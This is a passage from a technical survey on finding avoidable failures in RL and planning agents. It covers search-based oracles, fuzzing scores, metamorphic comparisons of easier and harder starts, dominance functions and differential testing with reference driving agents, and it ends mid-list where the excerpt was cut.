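Measuring how many failures were avoidable required an oracle that was always right. The agent failed in nine of the ten domains, all except Gripper. In six of those nine, the agent can undo every action, so every failure is avoidable. In the other three, a separate program for each domain decides whether a state is solvable. The numbers of states below are averages per task.

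| Domain | Test states | Agent failed | Failed states that were solvable | Failed states that lookahead confirmed as bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 145 | 116 | 100% | 65.3% |
| Satellite | 114 | 105 | 100% | 88.2% |
| Scanalyzer | 64 | 45 | 100% | 40.7% |
| Storage | 145 | 87 | 100% | 88.5% |
| Transport | 151 | 100 | 100% | 97.8% |
| VisitAll | 79 | 76 | 100% | 19.8% |
| Floortile | 186 | 185 | 4.6% | 0.7% |
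| MatchingBlocksworld | 139 | 131 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Spanner | 143 | 140 | 0% | 0% |

The Spanner policy failed from 98% of its test states, but all of those failures were unavoidable. The Storage policy failed from only 60%, and every failure was a bug. An engineer who used the raw failure counts to decide which policy to retrain would choose the wrong one.

The difference comes from dead ends. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor to a gate and must tighten the nuts there. Each spanner works only once, and the worker can't go back for more. The policy has learned to pick up the spanners on the way, but a random walk can easily take the worker past one that the task requires, and the agent then takes over in a situation where no policy could succeed.

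The quick check for dead ends misses most of these states because it uses a relaxed version of the task, in which facts that become true stay true. A used spanner still works in this version, so one spanner seems enough for all the nuts.

Favouring test states where the agent does badly can reduce the share that are avoidable failures. In MatchingBlocksworld, it cut this share from 5.9% to 1.1%, though a tester who counted all failures could easily mistake the result for an improvement. In Satellite, which has no dead ends, it raised the share from 16.9% to 85.7%.

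The oracles also found more efficient plans for some runs that succeeded. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, Aras found a more efficient plan from 90.1% of the test states and lookahead from 15.2%. In Blocksworld, lookahead did better, finding one for 49.0% of the successful runs, compared with 20.1% for Aras. The oracle that retraces the random walk found one for no more than 5% of successful runs in any domain.

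A full planner isn't necessarily a better oracle. Eisenhut and colleagues tried one that always returns an optimal plan if it finishes, with a limit of 30 minutes per state. In Transport, it confirmed 34.4% of the test states as bugs, counting both failures and wasteful runs. Lookahead confirmed 29.5%, and Aras confirmed 35.3% when paired with a faster planner for the states where the agent had failed. The optimal planner can't miss a bug if it finishes, so it must have run out of time or memory on some states.

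### Steering random walks towards bugs

A long run may mean only that the goal is far away, so the cost of a run is a crude sign of bad behaviour. Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024), in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, proposed three scores based on the shape of the run. Each score compares an earlier state A with a later state B on the same run:

- Loopiness is the agent's cost from A to B minus the estimated cost of returning from B to A. If the agent spends 12 units to reach a state only 2 units from where it was, the score is 10.
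- The detour score is the agent's cost from A to B minus the estimated cost of the best way from A to B. If the agent spends 12 units on a journey that should take 5, the score is 7.
- The surface score is the agent's cost from A to B minus the progress it made towards the goal. If the agent spends 12 units while its estimated distance to the goal falls from 30 to 26, the score is 8.

The tester calculates a score for every pair of states on the run and takes the highest. The random walk is then more likely to move to a neighbouring state with a high score. The tester estimates the distances from a relaxed version of the task, so an apparent detour may only be an estimation error.

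Eisenhut and colleagues compared these scores with unguided random walks and with a preference for costly runs. They collected up to 100 states per task in an hour, then searched for better plans for up to two hours. With at least one of the new scores, a higher share of test states were confirmed as bugs than with either older method in 8 of 12 domains for one type of neural network and 4 of 6 for another. In Beluga, a task based on unloading and storing aircraft parts at Airbus, the share was 51.8% with the detour score and 41.7% with the preference for costly runs. Many of the other gains were small.

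Unguided walks did best in Floortile, which has dead ends, with 11.3% confirmed bugs compared with 4.0% to 5.2% for the guided methods. The guided walks probably reached unsolvable states, as in MatchingBlocksworld.

Eisenhut and colleagues also tried the scores with exact distances instead of estimates. In theory, the exact surface score is ideal, because it is zero when the agent's run is optimal and otherwise equals the wasted cost. But exact distances often made little difference, and the researchers doubt that further scores of this kind will achieve much more.

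The two domains with dead ends are exceptions. With exact distances, the surface score's share of confirmed bugs rose from 3.9% to 31.4% in Floortile and from 13.5% to 66.4% in MatchingBlocksworld. This is probably because the score rejects states whose distance to the goal is infinite, and exact distances identify every dead end. The other two scores have no such rule, and exact distances did not help them in these domains. In tasks with dead ends, improving the detection of unsolvable states may therefore be more useful than looking for subtler signs of bad behaviour. But calculating exact distances requires solving the task optimally, and the comparison covered only about 180 states in Floortile and 520 in MatchingBlocksworld.

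### When the search finds nothing

One successful run proves that a failure was avoidable, provided the simulator has no chance events and hindsight can't have helped. Proving that a failure was unavoidable is much harder, because the tester has to rule out every alternative. With five possible actions and a limit of 200 steps, there are about 10¹⁴⁰ sequences. If a search tries a million of them without success, the failure may still have been avoidable.

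A search can fail to find a successful run even when one exists. In VisitAll, lookahead found a successful run for only 19.8% of the agent's failures, although all of them were avoidable. A tester who took the rest to be unavoidable would have excused about 80% of the agent's mistakes.

Sometimes a general argument can show that a failure was unavoidable, without a search. A car that starts ten metres from a wall at motorway speed can't avoid a crash because its stopping distance is much longer than ten metres. A relaxation, which is an easier version of the task, can also provide a proof, because if the agent can't possibly reach the goal in the easier version, it can't reach it in the real one either.

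In a small enough task, the search can cover every state the agent could reach. Mehta and colleagues ran this kind of test in a grid game where the agent must avoid lava. Even the largest grid, 50 by 50 squares, has only 10,000 combinations of position and heading, so a computer can check them all. The researchers' program classified an average of 6,815 out of 10,000 tasks as infeasible, and the agent with a correct model of the game solved all the others.

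The same program classified about 25 of 10,000 aircraft tasks as infeasible, but some of the 25 may have a solution. Positions and speeds in these tasks are continuous, so the search can't have covered every possible manoeuvre within its limit of 1.5 hours per task.

Failures that the tester can't resolve therefore need their own category. Suppose an agent fails 100 times. The tester finds a successful run for 40 of the failures, proves that 25 were unavoidable, and can't decide the other 35. The avoidable share is then between 40% and 75%. Leaving out the undecided cases would give 62%, but this assumes that they resemble the decided ones. That assumption may well be wrong, because a hard start with only one narrow way to avoid failure is especially likely to end up undecided.

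### Accepting a test only with a working solution

A tester can avoid many undecided cases by using only tests with a known solution. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as editing code, analysing data or helping customers. The language model chooses the actions, and the surrounding software, called the harness, executes them and returns the results.

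Each test consists of a working environment, an instruction, a checker that decides whether the agent succeeded, and a reference solution. A language model builds the test from a benchmark task that the agent has failed. The test then has to pass several checks:

1. The reference solution must succeed, and doing nothing must fail.
2. The source code of the checker must be open to inspection, with no hidden or external conditions.
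3. A separate language-model session reviews the test for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked answers. It can report problems but can't change the test.

If a test fails a check, the builder can revise it for up to five rounds or 30 minutes in total. In 1,451 rounds, the first check rejected 349 tests and the review rejected another 638. The source code inspection rejected none.

The most common problem, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned a pass without the intended work. Running the reference solution can't reveal this problem, because that solution doesn't take the shortcut. In 323 rounds, the checker did not test the requested outcome.

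Other problems made a test unfair to the agent. In 255 rounds, the checker enforced a requirement that the instruction did not mention, and in 220, the instruction left out a rule that the agent needed to solve the task. A reference solution can follow such a rule because its author knows the answer, but the agent sees only the instruction. Success is possible only with information that the agent doesn't have, as in the example of the obstacle behind a bend.

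Huang and colleagues manually inspected 20 randomly chosen environments and found that six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. One of the six definitely had a wrong answer. Such an error can pass the first check if the reference solution and the checker contain the same mistake. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of environments with either problem is wide, from about 15% to 52%.

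They ran 22 combinations of language model and harness on 347 environments and collected 1,244 failures. They checked nine environments in which every agent had failed, and the reference solution passed in each when they reran it. These solutions had already passed once before, so the rerun mainly confirms that the result was repeatable. As with the simple mazes in which several navigation agents failed, the tasks were possible even though every available agent had failed at them.

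To test whether an avoidable failure depended on some detail of one task, Huang and colleagues had a language model propose a cause for the failure and build new tasks that kept this cause but changed other features. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a new task might ask for a report on a database. Each new task needed a working solution.

Of the 119 proposed causes tested in this way, 94 had at least three new tasks. The same error occurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks for 20 of these 94 causes, in some but less than two thirds for 26, and in none for 48. In those 48 cases, the proposed cause may have been wrong, or the error may have depended on something specific to the original task.

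## Comparing the agent's behaviour on easier and harder versions of one situation

Even without finding a successful run from the same start, a tester can sometimes show that a failure was avoidable. If the agent fails a test but passes a harder version, it must have handled the easier one badly. Eniser and colleagues built a testing method on this idea by adapting metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering.

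Metamorphic testing checks how a program's outputs relate to each other, without checking whether any single output is correct. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. A tester may not know the factorial of 50, but the program's answer for 51 must be 51 times its answer for 50. A rule like this is called a metamorphic relation, and if the answers break it, at least one of them is wrong.

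Researchers had already used such relations to test self-driving cars, with rules like "slow down by 25% in rain". To write a rule like that, the tester has to know how a good driver would respond. Eniser and colleagues compare only whether the agent succeeds in each situation, so the tester only needs to know which of the two is easier.

### What makes one start easier than another

Eniser and colleagues call a start t a relaxation of a start s if, for every policy from s, some policy from t succeeds on every random seed where the first one succeeds. In Highway, their two-lane driving game, removing a car produces a relaxation, because a driver who reached the end of the road with the car present can make the same decisions and reach it without the car.

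The tester can then prove that an agent has a bug if the agent fails more often from t than from s. As before, P(π, s) is the probability that policy π fails from s, and Pmin(s) is the lowest failure probability that any policy achieves from s.

1. The best policy for s fails with probability Pmin(s). Since t is a relaxation, some policy from t succeeds on all the seeds where that policy succeeds, so Pmin(t) ≤ Pmin(s).
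2. The tested agent can't do better than the best policy, so Pmin(s) ≤ P(π, s).
3. If the agent fails more often from t than from s, then P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ Pmin(s) ≥ Pmin(t), so t is a bug.

The proof also gives a minimum size for the bug. The agent's excess failure probability at t is at least P(π, t) − P(π, s), and the tester can measure both probabilities.

Unsolvable starting situations can't cause false alarms. If every policy fails from a situation, every policy also fails from any harder version of it, so the agent never does better on the harder version.

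### One car removed

Suppose the agent is driving in the right lane behind a slow car, and another car just ahead in the left lane leaves no room to overtake. The agent slows down, follows the slow car and reaches the end of the road. The tester then removes the car in the left lane and runs the agent again. This time the agent pulls out to overtake, moves into the path of a fast car coming from behind, and crashes. It could have stayed behind the slow car as before, so the crash was avoidable.

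Other cars join and leave the road at random, so the tester repeats both versions many times. Suppose the agent crashes in 10% of runs with the extra car and 40% without it. The best policy would crash in at most 10% of runs with the extra car, and since removing that car makes the situation no harder, the same limit applies without it. At least 30 of the 40 percentage points are therefore due to the agent's errors.

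A comparison on a single seed proves less. If the agent passes the harder version and fails the easier one on the same seed, some policy would have succeeded from the easier start on that seed. The failure is then a seed-bug, but as in the two-lane example, it may not be a bug over all chance events. For example, an agent that stays right when the extra car is present and moves left when it isn't will pass the harder version and fail the easier one on some seeds, even if both lanes are equally dangerous.

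### Three oracles

Eniser and colleagues turned the proof into three oracles. Each one takes a test state and tries up to 500 random changes to it:

- The full-bug oracle estimates the agent's failure probability from the test state with 50 runs, then does the same for harder versions. It reports a bug if the agent fails less often from one of them.
- The single-seed oracle runs the agent once from the test state. If the agent fails, the oracle tries harder versions with the same seed, and reports a seed-bug if the agent passes one.
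- The extended oracle applies when the agent passes the test state. It tries easier versions with the same seed and reports each one that the agent fails.

The full-bug oracle can raise false alarms because it compares estimated failure rates. Suppose the agent is as good as possible and fails 10% of the time from a test state and from every harder version. If it fails 5 of 50 runs from the test state, there is a 43% chance that it fails fewer than 5 of 50 from a given harder version. With ten harder versions, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. Eniser and colleagues leave statistical confidence bounds to future work. A tester could guard against false alarms by rerunning each reported pair on new seeds and checking whether the difference remains.

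### Results on three games

Besides Highway, Eniser and colleagues tested agents on LunarLander and BipedalWalker, and designed the changes by hand.

| Game | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | remove a car ahead of the agent | add a car at a safe distance |
| LunarLander | lower the ground | raise the ground, up to a safe distance |
| BipedalWalker | smooth the terrain | roughen the terrain |

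The test states came from random walks of up to 3 steps in Highway and up to 25 in the other games. A state was kept only if it differed enough from those already collected. Each experiment was repeated eight times, with a limit of 24 hours per run.

Highway is small enough to compute which failures were avoidable, so the oracles could be compared with perfect ones. *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025) gives slightly different figures for the same experiments, with 30 runs per estimate instead of 50.

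| Average number reported in Highway | 2022 paper | 2025 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Full bugs: comparison with harder versions | 553.2 | 631.6 |
| Full bugs: perfect oracle | 588.7 | 650.1 |
| Seed-bugs: comparison with harder versions | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| Seed-bugs: perfect oracle | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| Seed-bugs: "keep the same action" rule | 40.3 | 38.5 |

In the 2022 paper, the full-bug oracle reported 94% as many bugs as the perfect oracle, and the single-seed oracle found 89% of the seed-bugs. The first percentage may slightly overstate the full-bug oracle's performance, because some of the 553.2 bugs it reported could be false alarms. The single-seed oracle doesn't have this problem, but it reports far fewer bugs because it ignores every state that the agent happens to pass on the chosen seed.

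The last row comes from a simpler oracle, which reports a failure if the agent passes a harder version and its first action there differs from its first action in the easier one. It misses many seed-bugs because an agent can start with the same action in both versions and make a mistake later.

At least half of the failures in LunarLander were unavoidable. According to Enişer, this figure comes from a search that tried every possible course of action from each failed state, with a limit of 15 minutes per state. The true share may be higher because the search could run out of time.

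In LunarLander, 98% of the reported seed-bugs were also full bugs (99% in the thesis). Luck can't explain this, because if the agent were equally likely to fail from both versions, fewer than half of the comparisons over 50 runs would show more failures on the easier one.

The way test states were collected also affected the number of bugs found. When the random walks sometimes drew actions from the agent's own preferences, the single-seed oracle found 59.1 seed-bugs in LunarLander, compared with 22.5 when all actions were random. Purely random actions put the lander in hopeless positions more often. Dropping the requirement that test states differ raised the count to 336.2, but the bugs were more alike.

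In BipedalWalker, the single-seed oracle found 13.3 bugs on average. Nothing random happens during a run, so these are bugs in the full sense. The agent failed from many more states, but nobody checked how many of those failures were avoidable, so the oracle may have missed a lot of bugs.

The extended oracle reported by far the most seed-bugs, about 16,000 in Highway and 17,000 in LunarLander according to Enişer. But it can report up to 500 versions of a single test state, and many of those probably have the same cause.

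The oracles are fast, but finding test states is slower. In Highway, the single-seed oracle took 0.4 seconds per state and the full-bug oracle took 10.1 seconds. Finding each new test state took 73 seconds because the states had to differ from one another.

### When an "easier" version is harder

The proof depends on the assumption that the changed situation is easier. Enişer states that in all three games, the decisions that avoid a crash in the harder version also avoid one in the easier version. The claim is convincing for Highway, where the other cars never change lane or speed.

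Whether removing a car makes the situation easier depends on how the simulator adds new cars. If a car can join the road only where there is a gap, removing one makes room for another, which may be in a worse place. If the simulator draws a random number for each car at every step, removing a car shifts the later numbers to different cars. The same seed then produces different traffic, so you can't isolate the effect of removing the car by comparing runs on a single seed. Comparing failure probabilities still works in this second case, because the distribution of traffic stays the same.

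In more realistic driving simulators, other drivers react to their surroundings, so removing a slow lorry may let the car behind it speed up and reach a junction just as the agent is crossing. An obstacle can also protect the agent, as when a crash barrier keeps a skidding car on the road.

An obstacle may also give the agent information. Suppose the agent can't see a queue of stopped traffic round a bend, but can see the brake lights of the car in front. Removing that car makes the situation no harder for a driver who knows the full state, but a driver who sees only what the agent sees loses the one warning of the queue. The comparison would then report a crash that no policy with the agent's observations could reliably avoid.

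In LunarLander, the same decisions may well fail when the ground is lower. Suppose a lander switches off its engines just as it touches down at 1 metre per second. If the ground is 2 metres lower, the same commands switch off the engines 2 metres above the ground, and under the Moon's gravity the lander hits it at about 2.7 metres per second.

This doesn't make the lower ground harder, because the definition allows the policy to change. A good pilot would keep the engines on and descend the last two metres slowly. But that takes extra time, so the landing could fail under a tight step limit. The pilot also needs enough control to slow the lander again, and may not have it if the lander reached the original ground tilted and was saved by landing on one leg and rocking upright.

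Smoother terrain in BipedalWalker raises the same issue. Removing a bump changes when the robot's foot meets the ground, so the old motor commands may make it fall. Since nothing random happens during a run, the definition requires only that the smoother terrain be solvable whenever the rougher one is. That is plausible for small changes, but Eniser and colleagues don't prove it.

Eniser and colleagues suggest some safer changes, such as postponing a deadline, widening a time window or adding fuel. A policy that met the old deadline also meets the later one. Extra fuel is harmless if it has no weight in the simulator, but it would make a realistic spacecraft heavier and harder to stop.

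A tester can also check a report by replaying the actions from the harder run in the easier version, with the same seed. If the replay succeeds, it shows that the easier start is solvable, so the tester no longer has to assume that the start was easier. If the replay fails, the start may still be solvable, and the tester can search for a successful run in the usual way.

### Why small changes work best, and what they miss

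The oracles find a bug only if the agent passes the harder version and fails the easier one. This is unlikely when the two versions differ a lot, because an agent that fails with two cars ahead will probably also fail with eight. Eniser and colleagues therefore make only one change at a time, such as adding or removing a single car.

Even with small changes, the method can't detect a failure if the agent also fails every harder version. In the earlier example, a car is 40 metres from a wall. The agent brakes late and crashes from any speed above 20 m/s, while a perfect driver can stop from up to 23.7 m/s. Its crash at 22 m/s is therefore a bug, but comparing speeds can't reveal it, because higher speeds are harder and the agent crashes from all of those too.

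The method therefore detects erratic behaviour, not general weakness. Even a poor agent would pass every comparison if its failure rate rose steadily with difficulty. The high detection rate in Highway suggests that the agent there was erratic, since the oracles found a harder version that it handled better for nearly every avoidable failure. The method could report far fewer bugs in a more consistent agent that had just as many.

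### Finding the relations automatically

Eniser and colleagues chose their changes by hand. Planning programs already use relaxed versions of a task to estimate distances, but those versions usually simplify the task drastically, so they are a poor fit for a method that needs small changes.

Eisenhut and colleagues found a way to compute suitable relations in classical planning. They use a dominance function, D(s, t), which gives a guaranteed minimum for how much cheaper it is to reach the goal from t than from s:

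D(s, t) ≤ Vbest(s) − Vbest(t).

A program splits the variables that describe the task into groups and calculates how much the values in each group can help. It then adds up the results to get D for any pair of states. The slow part runs only once per task.

If the agent's cost from t is higher than its cost from s minus D(s, t), then t is a bug:

V(π, t) > V(π, s) − D(s, t) ≥ Vbest(s) − D(s, t) ≥ Vbest(t).

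Suppose the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal is at least 2 lower from t than from s, and the agent reaches the goal at a cost of 10 from s and 9 from t. The lowest possible cost from s is then at most 10, so the lowest possible cost from t is at most 8. The agent's cost from t is higher than that, so t is a bug. A test that only checked whether the agent does better from the easier state would miss it.

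D(s, t) can also be negative. A value of −2 means that t may be harder than s, but by no more than 2. An agent that needs 10 from s and 15 from t therefore has a bug at t, because 12 would have been enough. So a comparison can reveal a bug even when the agent does worse from the harder state.

Eisenhut and colleagues built two kinds of oracle from this. The first changes one variable of the test state at a time, runs the agent from up to ten of the resulting states, and compares the costs. The second stores the lowest cost known for every state seen so far. Each time it finds a lower-cost plan for one state, it uses D to update the others, along with earlier states on the same runs. It can also run a short search from each test state to find lower-cost plans.

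They compared these with Aras, the program that improves existing plans, which they paired with a fast planner for states where the agent had failed. For six of the nine domains, the table shows the share of all test states that each oracle confirmed as bugs, counting both failures and wasteful runs.

| Domain | Changing one variable | Stored costs | Stored costs and short search | Aras and planner | Stored costs, short search, Aras and planner |
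|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Gripper | 11.0% | 32.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 0.7% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| Satellite | 42.7% | 52.7% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 58.1% |
| Storage | 10.8% | 3.8% | 25.5% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Transport | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.3% | 35.3% | 35.4% |

Changing one variable is the closest equivalent to the method used in Highway, and it usually did worst or nearly worst. One reason is that the policies ran slowly, so Eisenhut and colleagues could make only ten comparisons per state, compared with up to 500 in Highway. Storing costs avoids these extra runs by reusing ones the tester has already completed.

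Adding the comparisons to Aras and the planner confirmed few extra bugs in five of these six domains, but more in some of the other domains. In Blocksworld, the share of bugs confirmed rose from 28.5% to 34.7%. In VisitAll, the combination confirmed 82.0%, and no other oracle confirmed more than 76.5%. The oracles based on stored costs were generally faster. In Blocksworld, Scanalyzer and Transport, the oracles based purely on search took more than 30 minutes to catch up.

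These oracles prove that the agent could have done better, without relying on anyone's judgement about which state is easier. But they need a complete formal description of the task, which a physics simulator doesn't provide.

### Comparing rewards instead of failures

In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare rewards, so they can also detect runs that succeed but do badly. The agent's expected reward from the easier start should be at least as high as from the harder one. To test this, they run the agent N times from each start, pair up the runs, and report a bug if the agent earns less from the easier start in every pair. They used the reports to choose starts for further training in six games, which included simplified driving tasks.

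Because the rule requires the same result in every pair, chance rarely causes a false alarm. If both starts have the same distribution of rewards and N is 10, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,024. But the rule also misses large differences in failure rate. In the traffic example, the agent failed 10% of the time from the harder start and 40% from the easier one. If reward depends only on whether the agent crashes, the easier start earns less in 36% of independent pairs, and the probability that it earns less in all ten is about 1 in 27,000.

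The rule proves a bug only if the best possible reward from the easier start is at least as high as from the harder one, and being easier to survive doesn't guarantee that. For example, lowering the ground gives a lander more time to slow down, but if the game deducts points for fuel, the longer descent may reduce the best possible score. A perfect agent might then score less on the lower ground every time. Even a real bug of this kind may only waste fuel without causing a failure.

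### Over 100 reports in CartPole

Gross and colleagues applied the original idea to CartPole with their tool Gimitest, treating a smaller initial pole angle as the easier version. They found over 100 cases in which the agent balanced the pole from a larger angle but failed from a smaller one. However, the researchers don't prove that a smaller angle is easier, and it isn't always easier.

If a pole leans 10 degrees to the left and is swinging to the right at 40 degrees per second, gravity slows it to about 5 degrees per second by the time it is upright, assuming the standard settings and no push on the cart. If it starts at only 2 degrees with the same swing speed, it passes upright at about 39 degrees per second and starts to fall the other way, so the agent has to respond more quickly from the smaller angle.

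A competent agent could still keep that pole from falling. Each push changes its swing by about 17 degrees per second, so three pushes are enough to stop the swing. Nothing random happens during a run of standard CartPole, so a report is correct whenever the start with the smaller angle is solvable, even if that start is harder. Most reports therefore probably describe real bugs. The doubtful ones involve starts where the cart is already close to the end of the track and moving outwards, because there may be no room left to balance the pole. If any other agent succeeded from the same start, that would show the start is solvable and the report is correct.

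### Relations that only detect inconsistency

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MDPMORPH*, use nine relations that don't involve an easier or harder version. They expect the following from a sound agent:

- After a tiny change to the start, it chooses the same action, or nearly the same one if actions are continuous.
- After a tiny change to the start, its run ends in similar states.
- Two runs from the same start pass through similar states.
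- Two runs from the same start earn similar rewards.
- A longer run from a given start earns more reward than a shorter one, by at least a set margin.

Li and colleagues test each of the first two expectations with three kinds of tiny change (adding noise, shifting the values and scaling them), which gives six of the nine relations.

Most of the relations need a threshold for what counts as similar. Li and colleagues assumed that the original agent was correct and adjusted the thresholds until it violated none of the relations. They then damaged copies of its neural network, for example by shuffling weights or disabling a layer, and checked whether the relations detected the damage. On average, each relation detected 73% of the damaged agents in CartPole, 93% in LunarLander and 87% in BipedalWalker, or 84% overall. Every damaged agent violated at least one relation.

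Simply counting failures would have exposed most of these damaged agents. The original agent completed 95% of random CartPole tests, while the damaged versions completed 7% on average. Across the three games, only 9 of the 240 damaged agents did as well as the original.

The original agents also failed 5% of the random tests in CartPole, 4% in LunarLander and 10% in BipedalWalker. The relations detected none of these failures because, under these thresholds, whatever the original agent does counts as correct. Li and colleagues therefore recommend trained thresholds only for checking later versions of the same agent. A developer who knows the task well can set the thresholds by hand and test the original agent too.

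Even with well-chosen thresholds, a violation doesn't show that a failure was avoidable. A car heading straight for a tree may steer left from one position and right from another a centimetre away, and pass safely both times. The two actions are very different, so the agent violates the first relation without making a mistake. An agent can also satisfy this relation and still fail, for example by driving into the tree every time.

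## Comparing the agent with other agents

If another agent passes a test that the tested agent failed, the failure was avoidable. In differential testing, the tester runs a reference agent on every test the tested agent failed, and counts the failure against the tested agent only if the reference agent succeeds. Software engineers similarly give two programs the same input and compare the outputs. The tester doesn't have to know which starts are easy or search for a plan, because a successful run by the reference agent is already a plan that works.

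For a fair comparison, the reference also needs the same body and sensors as the tested agent.

### Two agents on 1,000 starts

Suppose nothing happens by chance, and a tester runs both agents from the same 1,000 starts, with these invented results:

| | Reference succeeds | Reference fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested agent succeeds | 905 | 15 | 920 |
| Tested agent fails | 45 | 35 | 80 |
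| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The reference agent succeeds on 45 of the 80 starts where the tested agent fails, so at least 45 failures were avoidable. Each of the other 35 starts may be unsolvable, or may be a hard one that neither agent has learned to handle. If 20 are unsolvable and 15 are hard, the tested agent has 60 avoidable failures and the comparison has found three quarters of them. But the tester doesn't know this split, only that the avoidable failure rate is between 4.5% and 8%.

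Comparing the overall failure rates, 8% and 5%, would prove an excess of only 3 percentage points. Running both agents on the same starts proves 4.5 points, because the reference agent's 15 errors no longer cancel out some of the tested agent's errors.

Using those 15 errors to estimate how many undecided starts are solvable is likely to give too low a number, because starts that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for others too. The reference failed on only 1.6% of the 920 starts that the tested agent solved. If it missed 1.6% of all solvable starts, only about one of the 35 undecided starts would be solvable. In the example, though, the reference misses 15 of the 60 solvable starts that the tested agent fails, or 25%.

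### A second agent as a validity check

When Kang and colleagues compared fuzzers, they used differential testing, counting a crash only if a separately trained agent completed the same test. For each benchmark, they chose the available agent that failed least often on random starts. In the table below, PPO and SAC are common training algorithms, and CaRL is a driving agent.

| Benchmark | Reference agent | Reference fails | Tested agent fails | Crashes that passed the check, as a share of random tests |
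|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | trained with PPO | 0% | 1.1% | 0.91% |
| BipedalWalker | trained with SAC | 0% | 1.6% | 1.81% |
| CARLA | CaRL | 2.5% | 7.2% | 6.61% |

Kang and colleagues don't report how many failures the check rejected. The last two columns are only weak evidence of this, because they come from separate sets of runs. In CARLA, the difference between them would mean the check rejected about 8% of the failures, but that difference is well within the sampling error. In BipedalWalker, the rate of crashes that passed the check is higher than the agent's total failure rate, which can only be due to chance or a difference between the two sets of runs.

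The reference agents have low failure rates on random starts, but a fuzzer looks for unusual starts, where they may fail much more often. The check may therefore reject many of a search method's failures either because the method tends to find unsolvable starts or because it is good at finding hard ones. Counting the rejections for each method would at least show which methods to examine more closely.

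### Reference drivers for self-driving cars

In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) used a version of this idea to test a path planner for self-driving cars, supplied by an industrial partner. The planner lists possible paths and picks the one with the lowest weighted sum of penalties, for example for hard acceleration. Calò and colleagues called a collision avoidable if the same planner with different weights would have avoided it.

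They compared two ways of finding such collisions. The sequential search finds a collision and then looks for weights that avoid it, while the combined search looks for both at the same time. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, and sometimes found them when the sequential search found none. The sequential search could settle on collisions so severe that no weights would prevent them, much like the fuzzers that drift towards unsolvable starts.

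*Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, a poster by the same group (Calò, Liu and colleagues, 2020), explains that the combined search looks for a large difference in danger between the original planner and the altered one, and for the smallest possible change to the weights. The new weights may prevent one collision and no others, so a follow-up method searches for weights that prevent several at once. Preventing one collision is enough to show that it was avoidable, but repairing the planner requires weights that work in more situations.

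Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) object in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* that this definition depends on one planner's design. If the planner's logic is wrong, or the car misjudges where other vehicles are going, every choice of weights may lead to a collision that a different system would have avoided.

Their own reference is a simple model of a careful human driver, based on a Japanese industry standard. They applied it to oncoming cars that make a U-turn or swerve around an obstacle. The driver notices the danger when the other car enters the driver's side of the road (or, for a swerve, the driver's lane). The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s². From 20 km/h, this driver needs about 10 metres to stop after noticing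 the danger. If an oncoming car at 10 km/h begins a U-turn 16 metres away, the driver avoids a collision, but at 15 metres the two cars collide.

Tran and colleagues ran their tests just on the avoidable side of this boundary. They tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, with and without an added emergency brake, and six neural-network driving agents. Of 426 runs, 176 ended in a collision, although in each test at least one system avoided one. Collisions on the other side of the boundary may be avoidable too, because the model driver brakes but never steers.

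*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a more lenient rule. It classes a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance, v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres. The formula includes no reaction time, so a car that hits a stationary obstacle at a steady speed of up to about 90 km/h counts as having had enough room, if the road was otherwise clear. The paper treats a collision classed as avoidable as only weak evidence of a correctable fault.

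### Blind spots that agents share

Tran and colleagues' results show how badly a set of reference agents can mislead a tester. In the swerve tests at 14 km/h, five of the six neural-network agents together crashed in 89 of their 90 runs, while the sixth, LAV, avoided a collision in all 18 of its runs. A tester with only the first five agents might well have concluded that the tests were unsolvable.

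LAV did no better than most of the other agents when an oncoming car made a U-turn and the agent was driving one lane further from it. LAV crashed in all six runs. An agent called TransFuser, which had crashed in every swerve test, avoided a collision in five of the six. A tester would need both agents to show that all these tests were solvable.

Adding more agents helps less if they are similar. Four of the six agents, including TransFuser, come from the same line of research, and all four crashed in every swerve test. A good set of reference agents should therefore include ones built in different ways, even if some perform worse on average.

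### Lucky successes

Chance can make the reference look better than it is. In one of the U-turn tests, Autoware drove at 35 km/h and avoided a collision in one run out of three. Suppose its true crash rate is two thirds, and a tester uses a copy of Autoware as the reference. The original crashes and the copy succeeds in 2/3 × 1/3, or 22%, of independent pairs of runs. In those pairs, the tester would report that the copy had avoided a failure, although the two systems are identical.

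More generally, if the tested agent and k reference agents all fail from a start with probability p, independently of one another, the tested agent fails and at least one reference succeeds with probability

p × (1 − pᵏ).

For p = 0.5, this is 25% with one reference and 48% with five. Adding references therefore reduces the problem of shared blind spots but increases the number of lucky successes. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, as the two-lane example showed. The tester has to run each agent many times and compare failure rates. If the tester picks the most successful of several references, they should also measure its failure rate on new runs, because its earlier success may have been luck.

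### A challenger trained on the agent's own test runs

Training a strong reference agent from scratch can take as long as training the tested one. Delta, the tool that He and colleagues built, trains the reference on recordings that the tester already has. It works in three stages:

1. Test the agent for crashes and other failures for two hours with the fuzzer CureFuzz, and record every state, action and reward.
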